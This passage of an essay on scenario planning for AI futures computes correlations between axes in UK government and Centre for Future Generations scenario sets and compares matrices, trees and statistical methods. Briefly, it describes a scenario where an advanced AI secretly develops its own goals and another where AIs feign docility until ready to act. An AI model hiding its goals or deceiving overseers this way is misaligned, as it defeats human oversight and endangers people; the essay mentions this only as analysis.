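| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The office published no correlations, but the scores are enough to calculate them. Phi is the yes/no version of a more general measure, Pearson's r, which also works for scores on a scale:

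r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are a scenario's scores on two axes, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages across all five scenarios. For access and safety:

1. The average scores are 2.6 for access and 3.2 for safety.
2. Unpredictable Advanced AI is 2.4 above the average for access and 2.2 below it for safety, and 2.4 × −2.2 is −5.28. The other four scenarios give −2.88, −2.88, −1.28 and −1.28, for a total of −13.6.
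3. The squared differences from the average add up to 19.2 for access and 10.8 for safety. The square root of 19.2 × 10.8 is 14.4.
4. Dividing −13.6 by 14.4 gives −0.94.

Openness and safety have close to the strongest negative correlation possible in the office's five scenarios. Both open scenarios score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5. The five scenarios would fill only two cells of a two-by-two matrix of access and safety, "open and unsafe" and "controlled and safe".

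The experts linked openness and safety because they thought open systems would be easier for criminals to misuse and harder for authorities to monitor, although they accepted that more people could also look for faults in them. This doesn't show that closed systems are safe. Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge describes a closed system that may have become too general to test in every use, yet it scores 4 for safety.

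The "open and safe" cell may also be empty because the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It had kept new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against them, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. The office might therefore have excluded a world of open and safe AI even if the experts had found it credible.

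For capability and access, r is +0.22, although the experts expected a negative link. They judged high capability most coherent with controlled access, since big companies would probably have driven the progress, and low capability most coherent with open access, since smaller developers could catch up. Two of the chosen scenarios contradict this. Unpredictable Advanced AI scores 5 on both axes, and AI Disappoints scores 1 on both. If AI Disappoints had scored 5 for access, as the experts' reasoning suggests, r would have been −0.49.

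Five scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures, so these correlations are evidence about the builders' assumptions and choices, not about how AI will develop. Builders who want variety also have a reason to include combinations they consider less likely, so a link they believe in can appear weaker or reversed in the set.

A correlation can also miss a relationship that changes direction. The experts thought safety could suffer at both ends of the capability axis. If AI advanced quickly, safety measures would lag behind, and if it advanced slowly, authorities might struggle to regulate many kinds of weaker systems. If safety were worst at both ends and best in the middle, the correlation could be close to zero even though capability strongly affected safety.

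### What changed in the 2026 edition

*AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the Government Office for Science in June 2026, has six axes. According to its glossary, axes should be "independent of each other", but an annex describes how each of the six is likely to vary with others.

Two of the changes deal with dependence directly. The builders separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects jobs. They also moved "constraints", such as shortages of data and computing power, from the access axis to the capability axis, where they saw "a more direct correlation". In the first set, the "controlled" end of the access axis had included high computing requirements and scarce inputs, so anyone who chose that end state was also making an assumption about what limits capability.

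The access axis, now called distribution, still combines the number of developers competing at the frontier, the gap between frontier and open models, and the price of using AI. The Transformation Economy scenario scores 1 because two American companies dominate, even though AI is affordable for most purposes.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
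|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The same formula gives the following correlations for the two editions.

| Pair of axes | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access (distribution) and safety (security) | −0.94 | −0.18 |
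| Capability and access (distribution) | +0.22 | −0.64 |
| Capability and use (adoption) | +0.49 | +0.67 |
| Capability and global cooperation | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| Capability and labour displacement | – | +0.76 |
| Adoption and labour displacement | – | +0.73 |
| Security and labour displacement | – | −0.67 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the axes changed. The new edition dropped constraints from the access axis and counts malicious use under security rather than under use. The second change should have strengthened the link between openness and poor security, but the link almost disappeared.

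Most of the drop comes from Take-Off's security score. The scenario scores 2 for distribution because a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the most advanced systems, and 1 for security because the best of those systems has secretly developed goals of its own. The scenario it replaced, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, scored 4 for safety. If Take-Off had kept that 4, the 2026 correlation would be −0.65 instead of −0.18. Knife's Edge had already covered the risk of misaligned AI, but the new set is the first to give a tightly controlled system a low score for security. The new set still has no open and safe future, since its only scenario above 3 for distribution scores 2 for security.

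### The missing scenario with capable, widely distributed AI

The correlation between capability and distribution changed sign mainly because the builders dropped or altered the scenarios that went against the expected link. They merged Unpredictable Advanced AI, which combined the highest capability with the most open access, into Take-Off because the two overlapped. They also lowered the capability of the Wild West scenario, now Open Frontier, from 3 to 1 to represent a slowdown. If they had left it at 3, r would have been −0.24.

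Small inconsistencies matter when there are only five scenarios. The narrative gives Slow Burn a 3 for distribution, but according to an annex, the builders set it at 2. Using 2 instead changes r from −0.64 to −0.47.

On either score, no scenario with a capability above 1 scores more than 3 for distribution. The 2026 set therefore has no equivalent of "fast and dispersed". An official can test a policy for a world with many frontier developers only against scenarios where progress has slowed.

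The evidence in the same document supports a link between capability and concentration, but not one strong enough to justify leaving out every future in which AI is both capable and widely distributed. The Government Office for Science suggests that slower progress may help open models catch up, but adds that the gap has shortened even though recent progress was rapid. It also says that a six-month lag matters less when progress is slow, which is the gap formula (rate × lag) in words.

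### Capability, adoption and jobs

The builders state that they generally assume higher capability will drive higher adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and earn more trust. They acknowledge that highly capable AI could still have low adoption if access is tightly restricted, or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist, and that it might then displace fewer workers.

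None of the 2026 scenarios describes that exception, since every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The first set included one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use. The builders later merged it into Take-Off, which removed the only scenario with either of two unusual combinations: capable AI that is widely accessible, and capable AI that people hardly use.

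When the Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios, it took advanced AI as a given for its purposes and focused on how the health system would use it. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was a sensible way to remove redundant scenarios, but all three score 4 or 5 for adoption, so dropping low capability also dropped low adoption. The depth of adoption was one of the uncertainties the department wanted to explore. The department then extended the scenarios and interviewed clinicians and others about them, which may have brought slow adoption back into the discussion.

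Displacement and adoption are still correlated (+0.73) as separate axes, but separating them distinguishes Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, two scenarios with equally capable AI and high adoption. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment remains stable. In Transformation Economy, companies automate whole roles and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. A labour ministry would need very different policies in the two, so the extra axis is worth having despite its strong links to the others.

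Security and displacement are negatively correlated across the five scenarios (r = −0.67), although the scenario builders argue that better security should lead to more displacement, because companies will give secure systems more autonomy. The negative correlation is partly due to Take-Off, where an arms race pushes people to adopt dangerous systems quickly, so the scenario combines the worst security with the most displacement. Reading the scores as causal claims would therefore reverse the builders' view of this relationship.

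### How CFG chose its nine parameters

CFG tried to remove dependence before combining parameters. It began with 25 that could affect major policy decisions and kept nine, partly for "causal independence". It rejected a parameter as "upstream" if it mattered mainly through its effects on other parameters, and as "downstream" if other parameters largely determined it. A global economic crisis was upstream because it would act mainly by reducing the money available for larger models. Job losses were downstream because they depend heavily on how autonomous AI systems become, as was rapid uptake of AI, for similar reasons.

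CFG removed two uncertainties that the British government made into axes. The British scores give CFG some support, since adoption and displacement correlate with capability at +0.67 and +0.76. But a parameter can depend on capability and still vary a great deal for other reasons. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy differ sharply over jobs although their AI is equally capable, and a scenario set without job losses as a parameter could easily miss that difference.

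The nine that remained were not fully independent either. Two of them are whether powerful open-weight models exist and whether any developer leads its competitors by at least a year. CFG says that powerful open models limit how far one actor can pull ahead. It claims only to have made the nine as independent as possible, which is a realistic aim when so many factors affect each other.

### The four exclusions

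CFG treated each parameter as a yes/no question, which gives 2⁹ (512) combinations. It then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It gives four examples. In the table, "automated research" means AI that can make AI research at least three times faster.

| What CFG excluded | CFG's reason | Type of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China and no treaty | Both cannot be true while companies lead development | Implausible |
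| An escalating race between the US and China without automated research | AI would not become a high enough security priority | Implausible |
| Unsolved alignment without automated research | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | Redundant |
| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | Left out by choice |

The first exclusion follows almost entirely from definitions. CFG's list of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than a year, and a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of everyone else. An American front-runner would then be at least a year ahead of China, so the lead could not be narrow. But when CFG explains the exclusion, it describes a narrow lead as at least a year, which would make the combination possible. The first definition also covers futures with a Chinese front-runner, because the best American developer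 would then be "less than 1 year ahead". Read literally, the exclusion therefore removes every future in which a Chinese company is the clear front-runner and there is no treaty.

The exclusion of an arms race without automated research is easier to dispute. Governments choose what to spend before they know whether a technology will work, so the United States and China could both spend heavily racing toward automated research that never arrives. The British scenario set also includes serious rivalry with slow progress as a plausible outcome. In Open Frontier, capability scores 1, yet the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence and states attack each other's computers. CFG defines its race more narrowly, as government projects worth over $10 billion in pursuit of a decisive advantage, so the two judgements don't directly contradict each other. But the situations are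 similar enough that the combination CFG excludes looks unlikely rather than impossible.

The alignment exclusion is the earlier example of redundant cells. Taken literally, it deletes the futures where AI stalls and alignment is unsolved, and keeps those where AI stalls and alignment is solved, which seem less likely. When two cells are redundant, it is safer to merge them and leave the second question open.

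CFG says it omitted open models without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse was more relevant and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The omission still creates a link between openness and harm. If the other three combinations of openness and misuse are equally common in the list, phi between the two is +0.5. Someone who saw only that list might reasonably conclude that CFG expects open models to cause disasters.

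### Counting what the exclusions remove

Suppose the builder simply deletes every combination that contains one of the four exclusions. The nine parameters then fall into separate groups:

1. Automated research, alignment and the arms race have eight combinations. All four with automated research survive. Without it, only one does, with alignment solved and no race. That leaves 5.
2. The front-runner, the American lead and the treaty also have eight combinations, and one is excluded. That leaves 7.
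3. Open models and guardrails against misuse have four combinations, and one is excluded. That leaves 3.
4. The last parameter, whether AI agents can do economically useful work, is unaffected and has 2 states.

Multiplying gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations, so the exclusions remove 302 of the original 512. CFG's notation for the open-model exclusion shows the guardrails in the opposite state from the one its explanation implies, but this doesn't change the count.

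The two exclusions for implausibility, if applied first, remove 176 combinations. The exclusion for redundancy then removes another 56, and the one made by choice removes 70. Almost a quarter of the deleted combinations are therefore futures that CFG considered plausible and distinct.

If CFG made other exclusions that it didn't list, 210 is only an upper limit. CFG then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten types of scenario, which involved many more judgements. It did not create separate scenarios for differences that left the main story unchanged, such as whether open models were available during an arms race.

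### Axes used only for display

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* describes five core scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings. The paper arranges the scenarios by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among several.

These are nearly the same axes as in the matrix of speed and concentration, but here they only display scenarios that came from the nine parameters. This avoids the worst effect of dependence, because an unlikely corner can stay empty and nobody had to invent a story to fill it. A likely corner can also hold more than one scenario.

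The display still leaves out much of what separates the scenarios. In Diplomacy and Arms Race, AI automates research at the same pace until 2027. Then a serious incident slows development in Diplomacy, while a state-backed training run speeds it up in Arms Race. Neither axis measures whether governments cooperate, which matters a great deal here. Big AI is also hard to place, because a few dominant companies are neither a single dominant actor nor an ordinary competitive market.

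The two endings of Plateau show that a position on these axes doesn't determine how safe open models are. Both endings start from the same slow progress and growing use of open models. In "A bright winter", the main training run disappoints, and existing open models keep prices low without causing a catastrophe. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds and another company releases a model of similar strength. Researchers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. The developers in the main story had released mostly older or smaller models, so "A bright winter" isn't really an example of powerful open models without misuse.

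### Late changes to the endings

CFG dropped two of its assumptions about dependence during the project. One, made in the first draft, was that an escalating race between states would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of rivalry, so CFG wrote two endings for Arms Race, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World".

CFG made the other change after Chinese companies released competitive open models, when it added an ending with many dispersed developers to the Takeoff scenario. CFG thought these releases made a decentralised and increasingly automated system of AI research possible. Its outside experts gave no structured feedback on this late addition, so it had less scrutiny than the rest.

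The British team responded to some of the same events in the opposite way. Its reasons for revising the scenarios include DeepSeek's cheaply trained model of January 2025 and China's later lead in open-weight models. Yet the team removed the one scenario in which highly capable AI was openly available, while CFG added a dispersed future to its fastest scenario. Neither team assigned probabilities, so the two sets don't directly contradict each other. But two governments that each relied on a different set would get very different impressions of whether fast progress must concentrate capability.

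### The OECD's matrix of safety and inclusion

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) used a two-by-two matrix with safety on one axis and inclusion on the other. Almost everyone prefers safe AI to unsafe AI and inclusion to exclusion, so one cell is the best, one is the worst, and the two mixed cells fall in between.

The number of those cells that are plausible depends on what inclusion means. If it means open access to the strongest models, the assumptions behind the first British set would make "safe and inclusive" the hardest cell to reach, and the realistic choice would be between the two mixed cells. If it means that most people share in the economic gains, competent government could promote both safety and inclusion. The two would then tend to rise and fall together, making the mixed cells unlikely.

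The axes also describe what AI policy is trying to achieve. A minister can't fairly test a safety policy in a cell that already specifies whether AI is safe, because a successful policy would move the world to a different cell. The Government Office for Science reduces this problem by leaving British policy out of its scenarios, but its security axis is still an outcome that policy could change.

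A ranked matrix is better suited to backcasting, in which planners choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. They need a credible path to the best cell more than they need four independent tests. Of the ten British scenarios, Augmented Growth is the closest to such a future, with a security score of 5 and rising real wages for most workers. In it, dangerous incidents drive much of the progress on safety and push governments to cooperate.

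## Building scenarios from dependent axes

The British government and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) both removed combinations from a long list before writing any stories. A scenario builder who finds that two chosen axes are linked has easier options, such as changing the axes, keeping them but leaving out a cell, or giving up the grid. The right choice depends mostly on why the axes are linked.

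### Changing the axes

Rewording an axis works when two uncertainties overlap in definition. Speed and concentration overlap if "concentrated" means that the leader's systems are far more capable than anyone else's. The capability gap is the rate of progress times the lag, so faster progress widens the gap even if the lag stays the same. A scenario builder could instead call capability concentrated if, in 2035, no more than two developers have systems within six months of the best. This removes the part of the link that comes from the definition.

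Rewording an axis takes little effort, but the new axis may measure something that matters less, since a government cares about what the leader can do that its rivals can't. Rewording also doesn't remove a causal link between the axes. If automated research lengthens the lag, the axes stay linked however they are worded.

In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) offer a useful test for labels, which is that the two ends of an axis should exclude each other and together cover every possibility. "One dominant developer" and "many small developers" fail because they leave out the world of 2026, where a handful of companies are closely matched. Roth and colleagues apply the test to a published matrix about digital technology, in which one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to a proactive state. They turn the four end states into four yes/no questions, which have 16 combinations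 of answers, and the matrix had shown only four of these. This shows what the labels left out, but the builder still has to work out which of the other 12 could happen.

Merging two axes into one makes sense when the uncertainties nearly always move together, including when they form a feedback loop. Roth and colleagues quote a 2011 textbook by Wright and Cairns that recommends merging whenever a team finds one of the four combinations implausible. The team then uses a third factor as the second axis. That factor usually ranked lower than the first two for impact or uncertainty, and it may also depend on the merged axis.

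Under the textbook's rule, builders would merge axes too often. In the earlier example with unequal odds, "fast and dispersed" was empty, but "slow and concentrated" had a probability of 30%. Merging speed and concentration would have deleted both cells. A builder should merge two axes only if both mixed cells are close to empty.

If two axes share a cause, the builder can use the cause as an axis instead. This takes more knowledge than merging the axes, because somebody has to identify the cause, and the cause may be hard to picture or observe. The new axis also hides variation that the cause doesn't explain. In the earlier example of chips and algorithms, both are fast in only 64% of the futures with enthusiastic investors (0.8 × 0.8), so a single scenario with fast progress in both would misdescribe more than a third of those futures.

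When one axis causes or provokes the other, the builder can redefine the second axis to cover only what the first doesn't determine. For example, an axis for whether the governance response is strong becomes one for whether governments would respond strongly to a given set of visible failures. In the worked example on alignment, governments responded strongly to such failures 60% of the time whether alignment was hard or easy, so the new axis is independent of difficulty.

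This remedy can replace implausible cells with redundant ones. In that example, failures become visible in only a fifth of the futures where alignment is easy. In the other four-fifths, the government has no visible failures to respond to, so the "easy" cell with a responsive government looks much like the one with an unresponsive government. A disposition is also harder to dramatise than an event, so the writers may have to invent an incident to show the difference.

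### Leaving a cell out

If dependence between the axes makes only one cell of the matrix implausible, the builder can write three scenarios and explain why the fourth is missing. This saves the work of inventing a story that nobody believes. But readers may mistake the three scenarios for low, middle and high forecasts and plan for the middle one. The explanation can also go out of date, so the builder should include the development that would make the missing scenario possible.

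If the corner is unlikely but credible, the builder can keep it as a labelled stress test. This is a scenario of a page or two in which the builder states the special assumption and doesn't present the scenario as equal to the others. A stress test for "fast and dispersed" might assume that a rival steals the leader's newest model. A busy official may skip anything marked unlikely, however, and a journalist may quote the scenario without the label.

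### Empty cells in the climate matrix

Climate researchers have published a large matrix with some cells left empty. Its columns are five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe how population, the economy and politics might develop this century. Its rows are levels of radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A level of 2.6 roughly corresponds to keeping warming below 2°C. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) reports which combinations six computer models of energy, land use and the economy could reach.

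*Scenarios towards limiting global-mean temperature increase below 1.5°C* (Rogelj, Popp and colleagues, 2018) then tested a stricter level of 1.9 W/m² with the same six models.

| Pathway | Did models reach 2.6 W/m²? | Models that reached 1.9 W/m² |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainable development | Yes | All 6 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Yes | 4 |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | No | None reported |
| SSP4, inequality | Yes | 1 of 3 |
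| SSP5, fossil-fuelled growth | Yes, except one | 2 of 4 |

Cells at the high-forcing end were empty too, because only SSP5 produced forcing as high as 8.5 W/m². Among the cells that modellers could fill, some were much harder to reach than others. In the representative model runs for each pathway, the average carbon price needed to reach 2.6 W/m² was about $9 per tonne of carbon dioxide in SSP1 and $25 in SSP5.

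The SSP3 cell is empty partly because of choices the builders made. Riahi and colleagues gave each pathway its own climate policies, chosen mainly to reinforce how hard or easy it already was to cut emissions in that pathway. In SSP3, poorer countries join the global effort only between 2030 and 2050, and policy does little to limit emissions from land. Riahi and colleagues acknowledge this and do not rule out that other plausible assumptions could fill the empty cells.

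They also distinguish scenarios that a model can't solve from scenarios that are impossible in the real world. A run may fail because the model lacks a technology, limits how quickly one can spread, or can't handle an extremely high carbon price. Rogelj and colleagues add that the cost of renewable energy has fallen further than it did in even the optimistic scenarios from 20 years earlier. They treat the share of models that succeed as a sign of how risky it is to count on reaching a target, which is more informative than marking a cell possible or impossible. An AI team could do something similar by asking six people to each write a history for the same cell and reporting how many managed it.

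AI scenario builders lack most of what gave the climate matrix its authority. The climate teams agreed on numerical targets and gave every model the same population figures for each pathway. They could compare the results with energy-use records going back to 1971, and they put the data in a public database where anyone could check an empty cell. AI has quantitative models of takeoff, such as Davidson's, but these cover the pace of progress, not how many developers share it. The British team and CFG define access to AI differently. Nobody has data from a period in which AI does most AI research.

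Climate and AI scenarios differ less on the political side. Experts wrote into a table their assumption about whether poor countries would join a climate agreement by 2030, much as an AI team would make an assumption about whether governments cooperate. That assumption helped leave the SSP3 cell empty, so better models alone wouldn't settle which AI scenarios are possible.

### Trees and the Five Worlds of AI

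Some questions matter only after a particular answer to an earlier one. A tree suits this kind of link, because the builder asks each question only on the branches where it makes a difference. The computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023), in *Five Worlds of AI*, sort the future this way:

1. Does AI progress run out of steam fairly soon? If so, the result is AI-Fizzle, in which AI has only a limited effect on society.
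2. If not, does civilisation continue in a recognisable form?
3. If it does, are the effects mostly good or mostly bad? The good version is Futurama, where AI remains a tool and reduces poverty. The bad one is AI-Dystopia, with mass surveillance, job losses and a tiny rich elite.
4. If civilisation does not continue recognisably, how do the AIs treat people? In Singularia they act like benevolent gods, and in Paperclipalypse they cause human extinction.

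A full grid of three yes/no questions (whether AI fizzles, whether civilisation stays recognisable, and whether the outcome is good) would have eight cells. AI fizzles in four of them. Two of these are implausible, since a disappointing technology would hardly transform civilisation beyond recognition. The other two needn't be separated, because AI has little effect in either. A single scenario, AI-Fizzle, replaces all four, which leaves five worlds.

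The tree separates worlds that call for different decisions. Aaronson and Barak think regulation in Futurama should prevent a slide into AI-Dystopia, for instance by using competition law to keep a few companies from holding all the power. In Paperclipalypse, they doubt that anything short of a worldwide ban backed by military force would help. One reader of their post noticed that the tree also explains why people concerned about AI talk past each other. One camp argues about Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the other about Singularia and Paperclipalypse, and each takes its answer to the tree's earlier question for granted.

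A tree takes little more work to build than a matrix, but the builder has to decide the order of the questions, and a question left out at the start is hard to add later. The physicist John Preskill asked which scenario covered a world where people become cyborgs. Aaronson answered that it could be Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on what one thinks of life as a cyborg. The post also acknowledges that people might disagree about whether the same future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The last questions in the tree therefore depend partly on readers' values, so two people could agree on every fact and still end up on different branches.

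Another reader, in the LessWrong discussion *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected that the tree groups futures by outcome and then represents each group by a world far from the others. That makes the groups look more distinct than they are. The criticism is fair, although Aaronson and Barak say they chose extreme cases and that the future could be a mixture.

A branch can serve as a warning sign only if planners can observe which way events have gone. In Paperclipalypse, the AIs may pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act, so the world would look like Futurama until it was too late to respond.

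Aaronson and Barak assigned no probabilities to their scenarios, but a tree can include them. In Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 245 forecasters collectively gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. The branch with powerful AI and a recognisable civilisation therefore had a 56% chance, divided almost evenly between its good and bad outcomes. The question closes in 2049, so the accuracy of these forecasts is not yet known.

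### Choosing a few scenarios from many axes

With ten uncertainties that are all loosely linked, a builder can hardly reword or merge every pair. An alternative is to estimate the links and let a procedure choose a few scenarios that are plausible but far apart. Aalto, Kuosa and Stucki (2025), in *Generating sets of diverse and plausible scenarios through approximated multivariate normal distributions*, propose these steps:

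1. Put each uncertainty on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is the expected outcome and the two ends mark extremes with a combined chance of about 5%.
2. Estimate the correlation between every pair.
3. Calculate the principal components, which are the directions in which the futures vary most.
4. Place one scenario at each end of the most important directions, for a total of two, four or six.

Ten uncertainties need only 45 correlations. A consistency check on the same ten, with four states each, would need 720 judgements.

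The procedure also gives a rule for when a two-by-two matrix should shrink. With two axes and a positive correlation of r, the variance is 1 + r along the diagonal from "slow and dispersed" to "fast and concentrated", and 1 − r along the other diagonal. The builder keeps the two unlikely corners only if

(1 − r) / (1 + r) ≥ c

where c is a threshold that the builder chooses. Aalto and colleagues suggest 1/2 or 2/3. At 1/2, any correlation above 1/3 leaves two scenarios. If the builder cuts each scale at its midpoint to get yes/no answers, a correlation of 1/3 becomes a phi of about 0.22. The illustrative numbers for speed and concentration gave a phi of 0.18, or 0.31 if every fast future involved automated research. The lower figure keeps four scenarios and the higher one leaves two. With a threshold of 2/3, both figures leave two, so the result depends heavily on a choice that has no firm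 basis.

When the procedure keeps the unlikely corners, it makes them less extreme. At a phi of 0.18, they are about three-quarters as far from the expected future as the likely corners are. "Fast and dispersed" then describes fairly fast progress with several developers fairly close together. This is a sensible compromise between deleting a corner and giving it full weight.

The method can't represent lopsided links, because a normal distribution always gives the two unlikely corners the same probability. It can't describe a world where "fast and dispersed" is impossible but "slow and concentrated" is common. A correlation also misses links that change direction, like the one the British experts saw between capability and safety. Aalto and colleagues think people tend to overestimate correlations when they have no data, and suggest not allowing any above 0.5 or below −0.5. That limit would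 prevent exaggeration, but it would also hide how closely two axes are related when they are almost the same.

A full probabilistic model, such as a Bayesian network or a simulation, can represent lopsided links between axes. It suits decisions that weigh costs against probabilities, such as how much to spend on preparing for each future. However, it takes the most work of any remedy, and most readers can't see which assumptions produced the result. The probabilities also depend on how finely the builder divides the axes. Two independent axes with two equally likely states each give cells of 25%, while four states each give cells of about 6%. Readers therefore learn little from a low probability for one scenario unless they can see the others.

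### Three remedies applied to speed and concentration

A scenario builder whose axes are speed and concentration could redefine the second axis, keep one corner only as a stress test, or use a tree. The tree's percentages come from the earlier illustration, in which fast progress had a 50% chance and AI did most AI research in 60% of fast futures.

| New second axis | Three scenarios and a stress test | Tree |
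|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, discoveries spread | Fast and concentrated | Automated research, the leader pulls away (24%) |
| Fast progress, discoveries stay secret | Slow and concentrated | Automated research, rivals keep up (6%) |
| Slow progress, discoveries spread | Slow and dispersed | No automated research, the frontier becomes too expensive for most (35%) |
| Slow progress, discoveries stay secret | Stress test: fast and dispersed | No automated research, the frontier stays affordable (35%) |

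In the left-hand column, the builder replaces concentration with how easily rivals obtain what the leader learns. Speed influences this less than it influences the final number of developers, and a government can affect it through security rules or publication requirements. Some link remains, because companies may become more secretive as progress speeds up, as Kokotajlo predicted. Each story still has to explain who ends up ahead, because secrecy alone does not produce a dominant developer if four companies make the same discoveries separately.

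The middle column is the easiest to explain to a minister and keeps the original axes. But it treats "fast and dispersed" as much less likely than the other cells, even though that cell still has a 16% chance in the illustration. The evidence so far for a link between the axes is not strong enough to justify this.

The tree fits the evidence best, because automated research seems to account for most of the link between speed and concentration. The builder gives concentration an 80% chance on one branch and 50% on the other, and does not have to correct for dependence afterwards. People can also track the answer to the opening question, since companies already publish estimates of how much of their research AI does. However, the tree no longer has speed as an axis, so it groups fast progress without automated research, which has a 20% chance in the illustration, with slow progress. A competition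 authority could accept that, but a labour ministry that needs to know how soon jobs might disappear should keep speed and drop concentration.

### Whether systematic methods serve users better

Defenders of the matrix point out that it is simple, quick and usable by a group with no training. Roth and colleagues note that computer-based methods have remained a "black box" to many planners, and a minister is unlikely to act on a scenario that the planners can't explain. Roth and colleagues criticise the matrix, but they accept that it is enough when two factors don't oversimplify the problem and the ends of each axis are mutually exclusive and exhaustive.

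Shell's Pierre Wack said the purpose of scenario planning was to generate options people would not otherwise have thought of. By that standard, a matrix with dependent axes can still succeed if the discussion produces a good idea. But the matrix is easy for groups to use, which may make such ideas less likely. Chermack and Coons, whom Roth and colleagues quote, warn that when many people have equal input, the scenarios can drift towards the average view and contain little that is new or provocative. Dependent axes make this worse, because the likely cells are the ones everybody already expects.

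A strong argument for systematic methods is that they expose omissions. A matrix can leave out most combinations without anyone noticing, whereas a builder who lists or scores the combinations has to give a reason for each deletion, which others can challenge. But the inputs still come from expert judgement. Aalto and colleagues, who favour a systematic method themselves, admit that biased judgements make it questionable whether highly complex methods add value.

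The evidence that scenario planning works is thin. Roth and colleagues cite several studies that found benefits, such as greater organisational resilience, but note that other researchers have called such evidence scarce. The evidence also concerns scenario planning in general, so it does little to show whether a matrix or a systematic method serves users better.

Aalto and colleagues propose a way to test their own method. A team would estimate distributions for around 30 topics, wait two to five years, and compare its forecasts with random guessing. It would also count how often pairs of outcomes moved in the opposite direction to the one it expected. This would show whether people can judge dependence, which would be useful for every method that relies on such judgements. Testing whether the method leads to better decisions would take a separate experiment, in which researchers gave similar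 teams the same problem, some with a matrix and some with a tree or a scored list, and compared their plans.

Until somebody runs such a comparison for AI policy, the best guide to choosing a method is how much time and money it takes. A team with one afternoon and a single decision to make should use a matrix, write a short history for each corner, and switch to three scenarios or a tree if a corner fails that test. A government that will use the same scenarios across many departments for years has good reason to pay for a systematic method, because a cell that seems redundant to one department may be the main concern of another, and each department will want to know why a future is missing.
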